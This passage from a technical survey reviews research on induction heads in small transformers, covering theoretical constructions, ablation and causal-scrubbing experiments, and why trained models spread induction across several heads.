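- The second layer's key matrix pairs each token with the mark that the first head leaves when it copies that token.
- The second layer's output matrix pairs each copied token with the direction that raises its logit.

The embeddings and value matrices can stay at the random values they had before training.

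Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, proved how accurate such a model can be. (This is a different group from the one that studied the "Mary and John" task.) They define induction slightly differently, as an average over what followed all earlier matches, weighted by how well each one matches. A two-layer model with one head per layer and no MLPs can compute this with an error of at most

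$$\frac{C}{e^{p}}$$

for texts of any length. Here $p$ is no longer the precision but a number that controls how quickly the first head's attention falls off with distance. A token $z$ places back gets a weight proportional to $e^{-p(z-1)}$. At $p = 5$, in a long text, the previous token gets 99.3 per cent of the attention and the remaining 0.7 per cent leaks to tokens further back. This leak shrinks as $e^{-p}$, and so does the bound on the error.

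Harder versions of the task need more layers but not more heads per layer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task in which the model must repeat the lookup $k$ times. If it finds that B followed the last A, it then looks for an earlier B, takes the token that followed it, and so on. One head per layer is enough if the model has $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, so two layers are enough for ordinary induction and five for eight lookups. They also prove that depth must grow with $\log k$ in models of limited size if a well-known conjecture about parallel computation is true.

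### Giving one head access to the previous token

The first-layer head fails because its keys leave out the previous token, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to put it in. In their "smeared key" models, head $h$ replaces its key at position $j$ with a mixture:

$$k_j^h \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

Here $\alpha^h$ is a number learned in training, and the function $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is 0.1 and the text is "D urs ley D urs", 90 per cent of the key at "ley" comes from the preceding "urs". A single head can now do both steps. It can find "ley" by looking for "urs", and it copies "ley" because its values are not mixed.

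With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, measured by how much the loss falls between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Two-layer models developed it earlier in training than with ordinary keys. Since the experiment added very little else, this is good evidence that one-layer models had failed to develop in-context learning because they lacked information about the previous token. Olsson and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about large models from this experiment, because other mechanisms may also contribute to in-context learning in those models.

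Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, extended the idea to values:

$$\hat{k}_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat{v}_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}$$

Setting $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_1$ to 1 and the other two to 0 makes a head match on the previous token and copy the current one. Xu and colleagues proved that one such head in a single layer can represent induction exactly if precision is unlimited. They also trained models with about 20 million non-embedding parameters on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. The one-layer model with shifting learned induction perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model, while an ordinary one-layer model struggled. An ordinary four-layer model learned no faster than the two-layer one.

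Taken literally, the claim that one head does induction is therefore false for ordinary transformers, but a small change to the architecture can make it true. Xu and colleagues have used this change in language models with up to 19 billion parameters.

### Using positions instead of marks

Models with position information in the residual stream can use an alternative algorithm that Olsson and colleagues call pointer arithmetic. An earlier head fetches the position of the first "urs", and a later head attends to the next position. Here the earlier head changes the later head's query (Q-composition) instead of its keys.

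Olsson and colleagues report evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2. Their models cannot use it, because they supply position information only when computing queries and keys. The lower bound allows for any use of positions, so it covers this mechanism too, which still takes two heads in different layers. But the earlier head attends to a previous copy of the current token, so a search for previous-token heads alone could miss it. A model that used both mechanisms might also keep some of its induction ability after losing all its previous-token heads.

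### Matching more than one token

Matching a single token is often ambiguous. In "x A B y A C x A", the token A has been followed once by B and once by C. A model that matches the last two tokens finds only one earlier "x A" and predicts B. In general, a model can look for earlier places where the last $k$ tokens occurred and count what came next:

$$\hat{\pi}_k(s) = \frac{\text{times } s \text{ followed the last } k \text{ tokens}}{\text{times any token followed them}}$$

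One way to do this is with more heads in the first layer. Wang and colleagues proved that a two-layer model with $H$ heads per layer and no MLPs can match the last $n-1$ tokens with an error of at most

$$\left(\frac{C_{n,q}}{H}\right)^{q}, \qquad C_{n,q} = O(nq^2)$$

for any whole number $q \ge 1$. For a fixed $q$, a number of heads proportional to $n$ is enough for a good approximation. The heads supply the second layer with the token one place back, the token two places back and so on.

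In this construction, several heads may have to work together to supply even one of those tokens, because each head's attention falls off steadily with distance. Suppose one head gives weights of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on to the tokens one, two and three places back, and another attends only to the previous token. Subtracting 0.9 times the second head's output from the first's and multiplying the result by 10 gives weights of 0, 0.9, 0.09 and so on, so the combination mostly retrieves the token two places back. Both heads attend most to the token one place back, so a researcher who looked at either attention pattern alone would probably call that head a previous-token head.

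Wang and colleagues also tested how many heads the task needs. With $n = 4$, a model with 8 heads and an embedding dimension of 8 learned it, while a model with 2 heads and a dimension of 2 failed. They conclude that the conditions in their theorem are nearly necessary. But the theorem also requires a dimension of at least 4 in this case, so the smaller model may have failed because its dimension was too small, and the comparison is weak evidence about the number of heads needed.

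MLPs can in fact take the place of the extra heads. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each can match any number of tokens if there are MLPs between them. These are the main alternatives:

| Layers | Heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a number that grows with the length of the match | none |
| 3 | 1 in each layer | between layers |
| 2 | 2 in the first, 1 in the second | between layers |
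| 2 | 1 in each layer | between layers |

The three constructions with MLPs store several tokens in one vector and use powers of 3 to record their order. With $e_x$ as the vector for token $x$, they need two summaries at position $n$:

$$u_n = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} 3^i e_{x_{n-i}}}{\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} 3^i}, \qquad v_n = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^i e_{x_{n-i}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^i}$$

The vector $u_n$ describes the last $k$ tokens including the current one, and $v_n$ describes the $k$ tokens before the current one. The induction head compares $u$ at the end of the text with $v$ at every earlier position. In the example above, $k$ is 2 and the text ends in "x A", so $u = 0.25\,e_A + 0.75\,e_x$. At B, which also follows "x A", $v$ equals this $u$, so their cosine similarity is 1. At C, which follows "y A", the similarity is 0.1. At a token that followed "A x", the same tokens in reverse order, it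 would be 0.6.

The three-layer construction computes $u$ and $v$ in separate layers, and the construction with two first-layer heads computes them in parallel. With one first-layer head, that head computes $v$ and the MLP computes $u$ from it. For $k = 2$, the MLP identifies and removes the oldest token, which has a weight of 0.75, then triples what is left and adds the current token with a weight of 0.25.

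To save heads in this way, the two-layer constructions use a residual stream of $6S + 3$ dimensions for a vocabulary of $S$ tokens, or 300,003 dimensions for 50,000 tokens. They also need more precision as $k$ grows. When $k$ is 10, the current token's weight in $u$ is only about 0.00003.

### From possible solutions to trained models

These theorems establish which models can contain a solution, but training may not find it. *What One Cannot, Two Can* reports that a two-layer model with one head per layer, trained on sequences where each token depended on the previous three, developed attention patterns much like those in the construction. But this model had no spare heads, so the experiment could not show whether a model with more heads would spread the computation across them.

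The theorems about training have the same limitation, because in both cases the researchers decided how many heads would do induction before training began. The theorem in *What One Cannot, Two Can* covers only single-token matching and assumes one head per layer and an MLP that already works. Training first adjusts how the first head weights positions, and then a single number that controls how sharply the second head attends. Wang and colleagues analyze a model with six trainable numbers and two heads in the second layer. They restrict one of these heads to positions and the other to content, so only the content head can learn induction.

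Trained heads may also compute a different function from the one in the proofs. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, a study of prediction in a controlled setting, disputes the common description of induction heads as simply counting exact repeats.

Even when one induction head is enough, several can produce exactly the same predictions. If a model has one induction head, we can add an identical head to the same layer and halve the output matrix of both. The two heads together then add to the residual stream exactly what the original head added alone. This also works with twelve identical heads, each with a twelfth of the original output.

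## Small language models taken apart

Identical copies of a head can share its work without changing the model's predictions, so researchers have to look inside trained models to see how many heads perform induction. The usual account of the circuit comes from language models with two layers and no MLPs, trained on ordinary text. Apart from a final rescaling, the logits in these models are the sum of a term from the current token and terms from the heads, so researchers can work out what each head adds. Later studies of similar models found that the account identifies the main parts of the circuit correctly but leaves out much of their input.

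### Reading the chain from the weights

Elhage and colleagues found the chain by comparing the weights of heads in different layers. They combined each head's query and key matrices into $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and its value and output matrices into $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. If a second-layer head $h_2$ builds its keys from the output of a first-layer head $h_1$, then $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ should respond strongly to the directions in which $W_{OV}^{h_1}$ writes. The composition score for keys measures this:

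$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \;\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The researchers replaced $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ with its transpose to measure Q-composition, and with $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ to measure V-composition.

In the simplest case, $h_1$ writes in a single direction and the keys of $h_2$ read from a single direction. The score is then the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Real heads use many directions, which lowers the scores. In a stream of 768 dimensions, two heads that gave equal weight to the same 64 directions would score 0.125, and two heads with unrelated sets of 64 directions would still score about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues therefore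 subtracted the score expected from random matrices.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" found that, in the model it analyzed, one first-layer head fed the keys of several second-layer heads, with no other sizable composition between heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two places back. The second-layer heads were the induction heads, and they showed the expected attention pattern on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times.

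The weights also indicated that these heads match and copy identical tokens. For every pair of tokens, the researchers worked out how much attending to one raises the logit of the other, and how strongly the head attends to a position marked with one when the other is the current token. If a head copies and matches, both tables should have mostly positive eigenvalues, because a positive eigenvalue belongs to a combination of tokens that reinforces itself. All the induction heads were at the positive extreme on both measures. These results add to the evidence from composition scores, by which the researchers had first noticed the heads. A high composition score shows only that one head reads from another, and the link could equally have steered attention away from identical tokens.

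The two layers could also work together in another way, with a first-layer head fetching information and a second-layer head passing it on through its values. Removing all such two-head paths at once made little difference to the loss, and the second-layer heads' own contributions mattered much more.

### A software error that hid part of the circuit

The chart made the circuit look simpler than it was. Elhage and colleagues later found an error in the library that had computed the scores. To save time, the library moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other. This leaves the sum of the eigenvalues unchanged, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, take

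$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The product $AB$ is zero everywhere, so its norm is 0, while $BA$ equals $A$ and has a norm of 1.

As a result, the chart measured something narrower than composition, namely how far the later head builds its query from the same part of the stream that the earlier head has moved information into. An induction head does this with the previous-token head's output, because it compares the current token with the mark. The faulty score was therefore high for the link that the researchers went on to describe and low for most others.

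In the corrected chart, the link to the previous-token head was as important as before, but two of the induction heads also relied on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Although the error affected only this chart, the chart was the main evidence that a single first-layer head supplied everything the induction heads used. The corrected result is more like what Elhage and colleagues had already seen in other two-layer models, where the inputs were more complicated.

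### Removing heads throughout training

A model's weights can show that one head is able to read from another, but not how much the model's predictions depend on that connection. To measure this, Olsson and colleagues trained small models with one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and saved each one 200 times during training. At each saved point, they removed the heads one at a time and measured the loss on 10,000 texts. They ran more than 50,000 ablations in total.

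They measured two outcomes. The first was in-context learning, again measured between the 50th and the 500th token. It grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the induction heads formed in the same window. The second was how closely removing a head reversed the changes of that window. They recorded how the model's loss on 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, changed between the start and end of the window, and how it changed when they removed a head. For induction heads, the two sets of changes tended to point in opposite directions, so removing the head partly undid what the model had just learned.

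In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, from the time they formed until the end of training. Removing most other heads made the in-context learning score larger. Olsson and colleagues suggest this is because some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of the language or from the earlier text, so a removal that harms the general knowledge leaves more for the earlier text to contribute.

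These results are good evidence about which type of head matters, but weaker evidence about how many such heads the model needs. The main experiments used pattern-preserving ablation, which hides the role of previous-token heads. They also removed only one head at a time, which, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, can mask the importance of heads that do similar work. The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because an MLP might use the output of two heads but work reasonably well with one.

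In the small attention-only models, the induction heads were all in the last layer, so they worked in parallel. In models with MLPs and five or six layers, induction heads tended to form in the second-to-last layer. In models with 24 and 40 layers, most formed in the first half of the layers.

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence by type of model:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
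|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades its evidence as weaker for larger models because it has no ablations for its full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. For those, its main evidence is that induction heads and in-context learning appeared at about the same time in training, based on only 14 or 15 checkpoints per model. It also gives examples of individual induction heads that translate or match categories. The paper points out that a common cause could explain the timing. If a model learns at that stage how to combine heads across layers, induction heads might form alongside other mechanisms that do much of the in-context learning.

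The table covers in-context learning in general, so it does not show how much literal induction depends on these heads. They could be necessary for all of a model's literal induction but only part of its in-context learning.

### Replacing a head's attention with a rule

Adam Scherlis, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported a replication in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His group had trained two-layer attention-only models and reliably found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. They then replaced a head's attention pattern with the exact pattern that a simple rule would produce. If the rule describes the head well, the model should perform nearly as well as before.

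They compared the result with the damage from removing the head. For instance, if removal raised the loss by 0.10 and the rule raised it by only 0.01, the rule would recover 90 per cent of the difference. For the previous-token head, the rule "always attend to the previous token" recovered 99 per cent. For the induction head, they used a rule that attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. If there is no earlier copy, the rule attends to the first token of the text, as such heads tend to do. This recovered about 65 per cent. Extending the rule to matches of two tokens in a row, so that after "A B C … A B" the head attends to C, recovered another 10 per cent.

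About a quarter of the difference therefore remained unexplained for the induction head, and almost none for the previous-token head. The experiment replaced one head's attention and left the rest of the model unchanged. It showed that the previous-token head attends to the previous token, but not whether the induction head also used information from other first-layer heads.

### Testing whether the textbook circuit is enough

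Theorists have built models that do induction with only a previous-token head and an induction head, so in one sense Barez and colleagues are clearly right to still describe the pair as a circuit sufficient for induction in the small two-layer model. But a trained model may use more than these two heads. A team at Redwood Research tested whether the simple circuit accounted for the performance of one such model, which had two layers of eight heads each.

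The team labelled heads by layer and position, counting from zero. They used attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads. They tested the model on web text, at tokens after which induction tends to predict better than a simple table of which token usually follows which. They chose these tokens by type, not by whether induction would have given the right answer in a particular case.

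Their method, causal scrubbing, tests a claim about which routes through a model matter:

1. Pair each test text with another text chosen at random.
2. Divide the model's computation into routes, making separate copies where several routes share a component.
3. Compute the routes that the hypothesis calls important from the real text, and all the others from the random one.
4. Compare the loss with that of the intact model. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should hardly change.

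This is resample ablation applied to many routes at once. *Causal scrubbing*, an appendix that explains the method, gives another reason to prefer resampling to zero ablation. A model trained with dropout might respond to a zero by switching to a spare component, which would make the missing component appear useless. Replacing the component's output with its output on another text doesn't signal that the component is missing.

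When both induction heads received only the random text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. This gap of 0.053 became the scale for all later tests:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{0.213 - \text{loss under the hypothesis}}{0.053}$$

The gap is small because the model predicts these tokens well anyway. It amounts to a drop in the typical probability of the right token from about 85 to 81 per cent. According to the appendix, the percentages used to score hypotheses should not be read as true fractions, since they can be negative or exceed 100. They are useful mainly for comparing hypotheses.

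The textbook account makes three claims about the induction heads:

- Their values come from the embedding of the token they copy.
- Their queries come from the embedding of the current token.
- Their keys come from the previous-token head, which reads only the token just before.

When the team tested each claim alone, leaving the other two inputs intact, the claim about values recovered 90 per cent of the gap, the claim about keys 79 per cent and the claim about queries 51 per cent. All three together recovered only 35 per cent, lowering the loss from 0.213 to about 0.194.

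Some of the researchers behind the original work on induction heads expected this result. When the Redwood team described the experiment to them in advance, their guesses about the joint figure were roughly right.

### How three good scores can give a poor one

An induction head needs three inputs. Each separate test damages only one of them, so it is less demanding than the joint test, which damages all three at once.

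The damage compounds because the attention score for a position is the product of a query and a key. Suppose the right position has a score of 10 and 100 other positions have a score of 0. The right position then receives 99.5 per cent of the attention. If a simplified query keeps only 70 per cent of its useful strength, the score falls to 7 and the attention to 92 per cent, a drop of about 8 percentage points. A simplified key that keeps 70 per cent has the same effect. With both, the score is $10 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 4.9$ and the attention falls to 57 per cent, a drop of 42 points.

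In the Redwood experiment, multiplying the three separate results gives a good estimate of the joint one:

$$0.51 \times 0.79 \times 0.90 \approx 0.36$$

The measured figure was 0.35. Adding up the three shortfalls of 49, 21 and 10 points would instead predict that only 20 per cent survives. The multiplication is a rule of thumb and nothing in the method guarantees it, but it also works for the five improved hypotheses that the team tried next. These are the results in per cent, with the product of the three separate figures in the last column:

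| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 | 36 |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 | 63 |
| Adds a context of three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 | 77 |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 | 92 |
| Treats copies of a token as the token itself | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 | 86 |
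| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 | 88 |

One route can therefore score high even when the whole circuit is poorly explained. Three equally good claims would each have to recover about 97 per cent to recover 90 per cent jointly.

### What the textbook circuit leaves out

The largest improvement came from letting the induction heads use all the first-layer heads in a limited way. Many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, and each of these adds a transformed version of the current token to the stream, alongside the token's original embedding. The second hypothesis let the induction heads use these versions, but took the first-layer attention weights from the random text. The first-layer heads could then help only through their usual tendency to attend to the current or previous token. This raised the joint score from 35 to 62 per cent.

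In the textbook circuit, the query depends on one token and the key on the token before the one to be copied. The third hypothesis let each depend on the two preceding tokens as well. An induction head can then respond more strongly when two tokens match, as in "D urs ley … D urs", than when only one does. The joint score rose to 76 per cent. Of the sets of positions the team tried, this was the smallest that captured nearly all of the benefit. Scherlis had found the same kind of matching when he added two-token matches to his rule.

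Three first-layer heads, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, often attended to every earlier copy of the current token, a pattern that could not be described by the average. At the last " Democratic" in a political text, for example, head 0.2 attended to all occurrences of that word. In this model, position information affects only queries and keys, so a first-layer head copies the same vector from each occurrence. Spreading attention over five copies of " Democratic" therefore has the same effect as attending to the current one alone.

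This equivalence fails when the attention weights come from another text. Those weights fall on positions where the other text had a copy, but the real text has unrelated words there. If such a head gives the current position an average weight of 0.3, the borrowed weights might supply only 30 per cent of a signal that the intact head supplies in full.

Running these three heads and the previous-token head normally in the queries and keys raised the joint score to 91 per cent. But this hypothesis explains little about what the four heads do, because it leaves them unchanged. The team therefore tested the more specific claim that heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 act as if they always attended to the current token. They applied this claim to the queries and returned to the earlier, stricter treatment of the keys. The joint score was slightly lower, at 86 per cent, but the explanation was much more informative.

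Some of the remaining loss came from the previous-token head, which does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, the head at "ve" tends to skip the apostrophe and attend to "I". At a full stop, the head often attends more than usual to the current token. When the team borrowed attention weights only from positions of the same kind, typical or exceptional, the joint score rose to 89 per cent.

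This is compatible with Scherlis's result that exact previous-token attention recovered 99 per cent, because the two experiments replaced the head's attention with different things. Scherlis used a rule that always pointed to the previous token, whereas the later team borrowed weights from a random text, which sometimes come from one of the head's exceptions and point elsewhere just when the induction head needs the mark. The comparisons also had different denominators, since Scherlis measured against the removal of the previous-token head and the later team against the loss of both induction heads.

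### A stricter measure

The Redwood percentages compare average losses, which can make an explanation look better than it is. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 1 on each of two tokens, and 2 on each without its induction heads. A hypothesis that gives losses of 0.5 and 1.5 has the right average, so it scores 100 per cent, although it is wrong about both tokens.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, avoided this by measuring the absolute change in loss on each token before averaging. In the example, the hypothesis is off by 0.5 per token, compared with 1 when the heads are missing, so it would score 50 per cent. They also work at Redwood, and their model appears to be the same one, with the same architecture, training text and numbers for the previous-token and induction heads. They used all tokens, not just those where induction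 is likely to help.

The textbook circuit did worse on this measure, recovering 64 per cent for values, 49 per cent for queries, 53 per cent for keys, and 28 per cent for all three together. Multiplying the three separate figures gives only 17 per cent, so the rule of thumb from the other experiment does not hold for absolute changes.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then let the induction heads read the relevant token through all eight first-layer heads as well as directly. The score rose to 86 per cent for values, 73 per cent for queries and 49 per cent for everything together, but only to 56 per cent for keys. The keys could depend on the preceding token but on nothing earlier, and the researchers conclude that the induction heads use those earlier tokens too. The Redwood team had reached the same conclusion by widening the context to three tokens.

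The exact percentages depend heavily on the tokens and the measure. For keys, the textbook claim recovers 79 per cent in one study and 53 per cent in the other, even though the second study allowed the previous-token head to read any earlier token and the first allowed it to read only the one before. But in both studies, the simple chain accounts for only about a third of what the induction heads contribute, and most of the improvement comes from adding inputs from the first layer.

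### A narrow end and a wide beginning

In these models, the last step of induction is concentrated in a few heads. In the Redwood model, two of the eight heads in the second layer show the induction pattern. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports the same number in another two-layer model with eight heads per layer, trained on different text. The gap between the induction heads and the other heads can also be large. In the small masked diffusion models of *Induction in Both Directions*, the second-layer induction heads gave between 25 and 70 per cent of their attention to the right position, while the next-highest head gave about 3 per cent. The deeper models in that paper also had a weaker group of similar heads in the final layer.

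The inputs to the last step are spread across more heads. Several first-layer heads pass on the identity of the current token, which is already present in the embedding. The induction heads have learned to read this information in more than one form, but that does not make the algorithm more complicated. Other heads supply earlier tokens, which does change the algorithm because it allows longer matches. Some first-layer heads may also duplicate the previous-token step. The Redwood team suspected this and allowed for it in their second hypothesis, but they did not measure it separately from the other average effects.

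Even when many earlier heads feed an induction head, one can dominate. In every run in *Induction in Both Directions*, a single previous-token head and a single next-token head stood out in the first layer. In the Redwood model, the previous-token head recovered 79 per cent of the gap when it alone supplied the keys. *Embryology of a Language Model* lists two previous-token heads and one current-token head in its model, so the number of early heads involved differs even between models of the same size.

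The evidence that the last step is concentrated in a few heads is also less complete than the percentages suggest. The Redwood team chose heads 1.5 and 1.6 by eye and defined zero on their scale as the loss when both received the wrong text. Their scores measure what feeds these two heads, and any induction by the other six heads in the layer would not have affected the scale. The team also treated the pair as a unit, so the experiment cannot show whether the two heads duplicate each other or handle different cases.

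## Small models trained on an artificial matching task

To find out what induction heads do individually, Singh and colleagues studied eight second-layer heads. They removed each head in turn, then kept each one without the others, and finally retrained the model with only one of the eight switched on. They could run so many variants because their models were tiny, and a training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. The tradeoff was that the models learned a task much simpler than predicting text.

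### A choice between two labels

Each sequence contains an image, its label, a second image, its label, and then one of the two images again. The model must give the label that followed that image earlier, so "A 0 B 1 A" should continue with 0. The images are handwritten characters, which a separate image network turns into vectors. The main experiments use 50 characters and five labels. The pairing of characters with labels changes from sequence to sequence, so memorising pairs does not help the model.

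The models have two layers of eight heads, no MLPs and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. Early in training they learn to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, and accuracy stays at about 50 per cent for a long time. The loss then drops suddenly and accuracy reaches 99.99 per cent. The models also do well on characters they have never seen and on pairs of labels that never appeared together in training, so they have learned to match and copy.

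Singh and colleagues measure the induction strength of a head as its attention from the last position to the correct label, minus its attention to the other label. For "A 0 B 1 A" this is

$$S = a_{5,2} - a_{5,4}$$

A head with weights of 0.8 and 0.1 in those two places has a strength of 0.7. A head that spreads its attention evenly has a strength of 0, although its induction score, described earlier, would be above 0. By the end of training, all eight second-layer heads showed some induction. Head 3, which had formed first, was the strongest.

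Like the induction score, this measure depends only on where a head attends. In a side experiment, the researchers forced one head to attend only to the wrong label, which gave it a strength of $-1$. The model still learned the task by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one.

### Removing one head and keeping one head

The two kinds of ablation give very different impressions of the same trained model:

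| Second-layer heads in place | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99 |
| All but one of the seven weaker heads | almost unchanged |
| All but Head 3 | about 98 to 99 |
| Only Head 3 | about 98 |
| Only Head 2 | 75 |
| Only Head 5 | 65 |

The figure for removing Head 3 is a range because the paper reports both a 1 per cent decrease and an accuracy of around 98 per cent. Either way, the seven weaker heads together do about as well as Head 3 alone. Removing Head 2 has almost no effect, yet on its own it gets 75 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between the two labels. For this reason, the paper warns against relying on knock-outs.

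Self-repair cannot explain the result, because all eight heads are in the last layer and none can change its output when another is removed. The redundancy is therefore spare capacity that was already active before any head was removed, and it arose without dropout.

Singh and colleagues describe the heads as additive. In a further test, they switched the heads on in order of strength, and the loss fell with each added head, whether or not they included Head 3. Part of this additivity comes from the architecture, since the outputs of last-layer heads add up in the residual stream. The experiment also shows that each weaker head, on balance, moves the output towards the correct label, but not that they do this on the same sequences.

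### Three previous-token heads and five others

In the first layer, the researchers identified Heads 1, 2 and 5 as previous-token heads from their attention patterns. They then removed groups of first-layer heads in two ways. One was pattern-preserving ablation, which holds the second layer's attention fixed, and the other was value-preserving ablation, which holds its values fixed instead. These are the resulting accuracies in per cent:

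| First-layer heads removed | Attention held fixed | Values held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 1, 2 and 5 | 99.85 | 69.87 |
| The other five | 34.27 | 99.32 |
| All eight | 55 | 11 |

Heads 1, 2 and 5 thus help the second layer find the right position, while the other five contribute to what it copies from there. Each group contributes almost nothing to the other's task. The textbook circuit leaves out these five heads, because its induction head copies a token straight from the token's embedding. That circuit did describe copying in the Redwood model quite well.

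With attention held fixed, removing five heads unexpectedly does more damage than removing all eight. This is probably because the output of the previous-token heads also enters the values and interferes with copying once the other five heads are gone. Removing previous-token heads one at a time under the same conditions sometimes improved performance.

To trace the wiring, Singh and colleagues kept one head in each layer and held the second layer's values fixed. Six of the 64 possible pairs stood out as working routes:

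- first-layer Head 1 to second-layer Head 3
- first-layer Head 2 to second-layer Heads 1, 2 and 3
- first-layer Head 5 to second-layer Heads 1 and 3

The best pair, Head 2 with Head 3, reached 90 per cent. One previous-token head can therefore serve several induction heads, and one induction head can use several previous-token heads. Removing first-layer heads one at a time had again obscured most of these connections, since only Head 2 seemed to matter much. Composition scores identified the strongest connections but were much noisier.

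In the test that gave 90 per cent, the values came from the intact model and depended partly on the five other first-layer heads, so the result does not show that two heads can do the whole task. Similarly, the 98 per cent for Head 3 does not show that it can do the task alone, because all eight first-layer heads were active in that test.

### Intervening while the model learns

Ablating heads after training cannot show whether the spare ones mattered during it. Singh and colleagues therefore developed a method called clamping, which holds chosen activations at set values throughout training while the rest of the model learns.

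The researchers first trained the model with only one of its eight second-layer heads active, repeating this for each head. Every head learned the task almost perfectly on its own, but more slowly than the full model. They conclude that a network uses additional heads to learn faster, even when it doesn't need them. In a follow-up with Head 3 and any one other head active, the loss curve nearly matched that of the full model, so most of the speedup came from adding a second head.

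To study the long plateau and the sudden drop after it, the researchers clamped individual steps of induction to their ideal behaviour and watched how the model learned the rest. When they fixed one first-layer head to perfect previous-token attention, the sudden drop remained. When they provided the whole first-layer step, the drop took about 75,000 sequences instead of 200,000. When they provided all the matching, the plateau disappeared and the model learned to copy smoothly. They conclude that the model has to get three parts right together: marking each position with the previous token, matching the current token to the marks, and copying the label.

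A small mathematical model shows why three such parts produce a plateau. In a version with single numbers instead of vectors, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

and gradient descent changes $a$ at a rate proportional to $(1 - abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as large. Each part learns slowly until the other two are useful. This is distribution in the sense of a chain, and it would hold even with one head per step.

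The same reasoning suggests how spare heads might speed up learning, though the paper does not test this. A previous-token head receives a training signal through every second-layer head that has begun to use its output, so more of these second-layer heads could strengthen the signal. But more previous-token heads do not always help, since learning slowed severely when the researchers forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token. They suspect some of those heads are needed to make copying easier.

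### Why more than one head forms

Spare heads speed up learning, but that alone does not explain why they form, because under gradient descent each head must reduce the loss at the time it develops. One possibility is that the heads, which start from different random weights, all improve at once, and the one with the best start becomes the strongest. Head 3 fits this account, since it learned fastest alone and was the strongest in the full model. Head 1 does not, since it was the second to appear in the full model but the third slowest to learn alone. Across 40 heads from five random initialisations, those that learned faster alone tended to end up stronger, but this correlation was weaker than the one between strength and accuracy.

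Another possibility is that later heads correct the errors that earlier ones leave. Head 3 alone gets 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong. If Head 5 had formed to fix those errors, it should do better on them than its usual accuracy of 65 per cent. It gets 56 per cent, which suggests that these sequences are simply harder. A second test gave the idea some support, though Singh and colleagues leave the question open. When they gave each head perfect attention, to isolate its copying, Head 3 did relatively badly on two of the five labels, on which Heads 1 and 5 made almost no errors.

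Theoretical work on other tasks offers a simpler explanation, that similar heads receive similar training signals. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained one-layer models to predict a token from three groups of earlier positions, the first of which mattered most. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the first group. One had moved to the second group by step 300, but the heads did not each have their own group until about step 1,000. When all the heads' attention weights started at exactly zero, the heads never separated and the model learned only the first pattern.

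*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) reports the same order in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. All heads first align with the strongest average signal and begin to differ later. If induction works in the same way, the artificial task would be especially likely to produce duplicate heads, because it rewards only one way of choosing a position and so does little to make the heads differ. Neither study trained its models on induction, so this is an inference.

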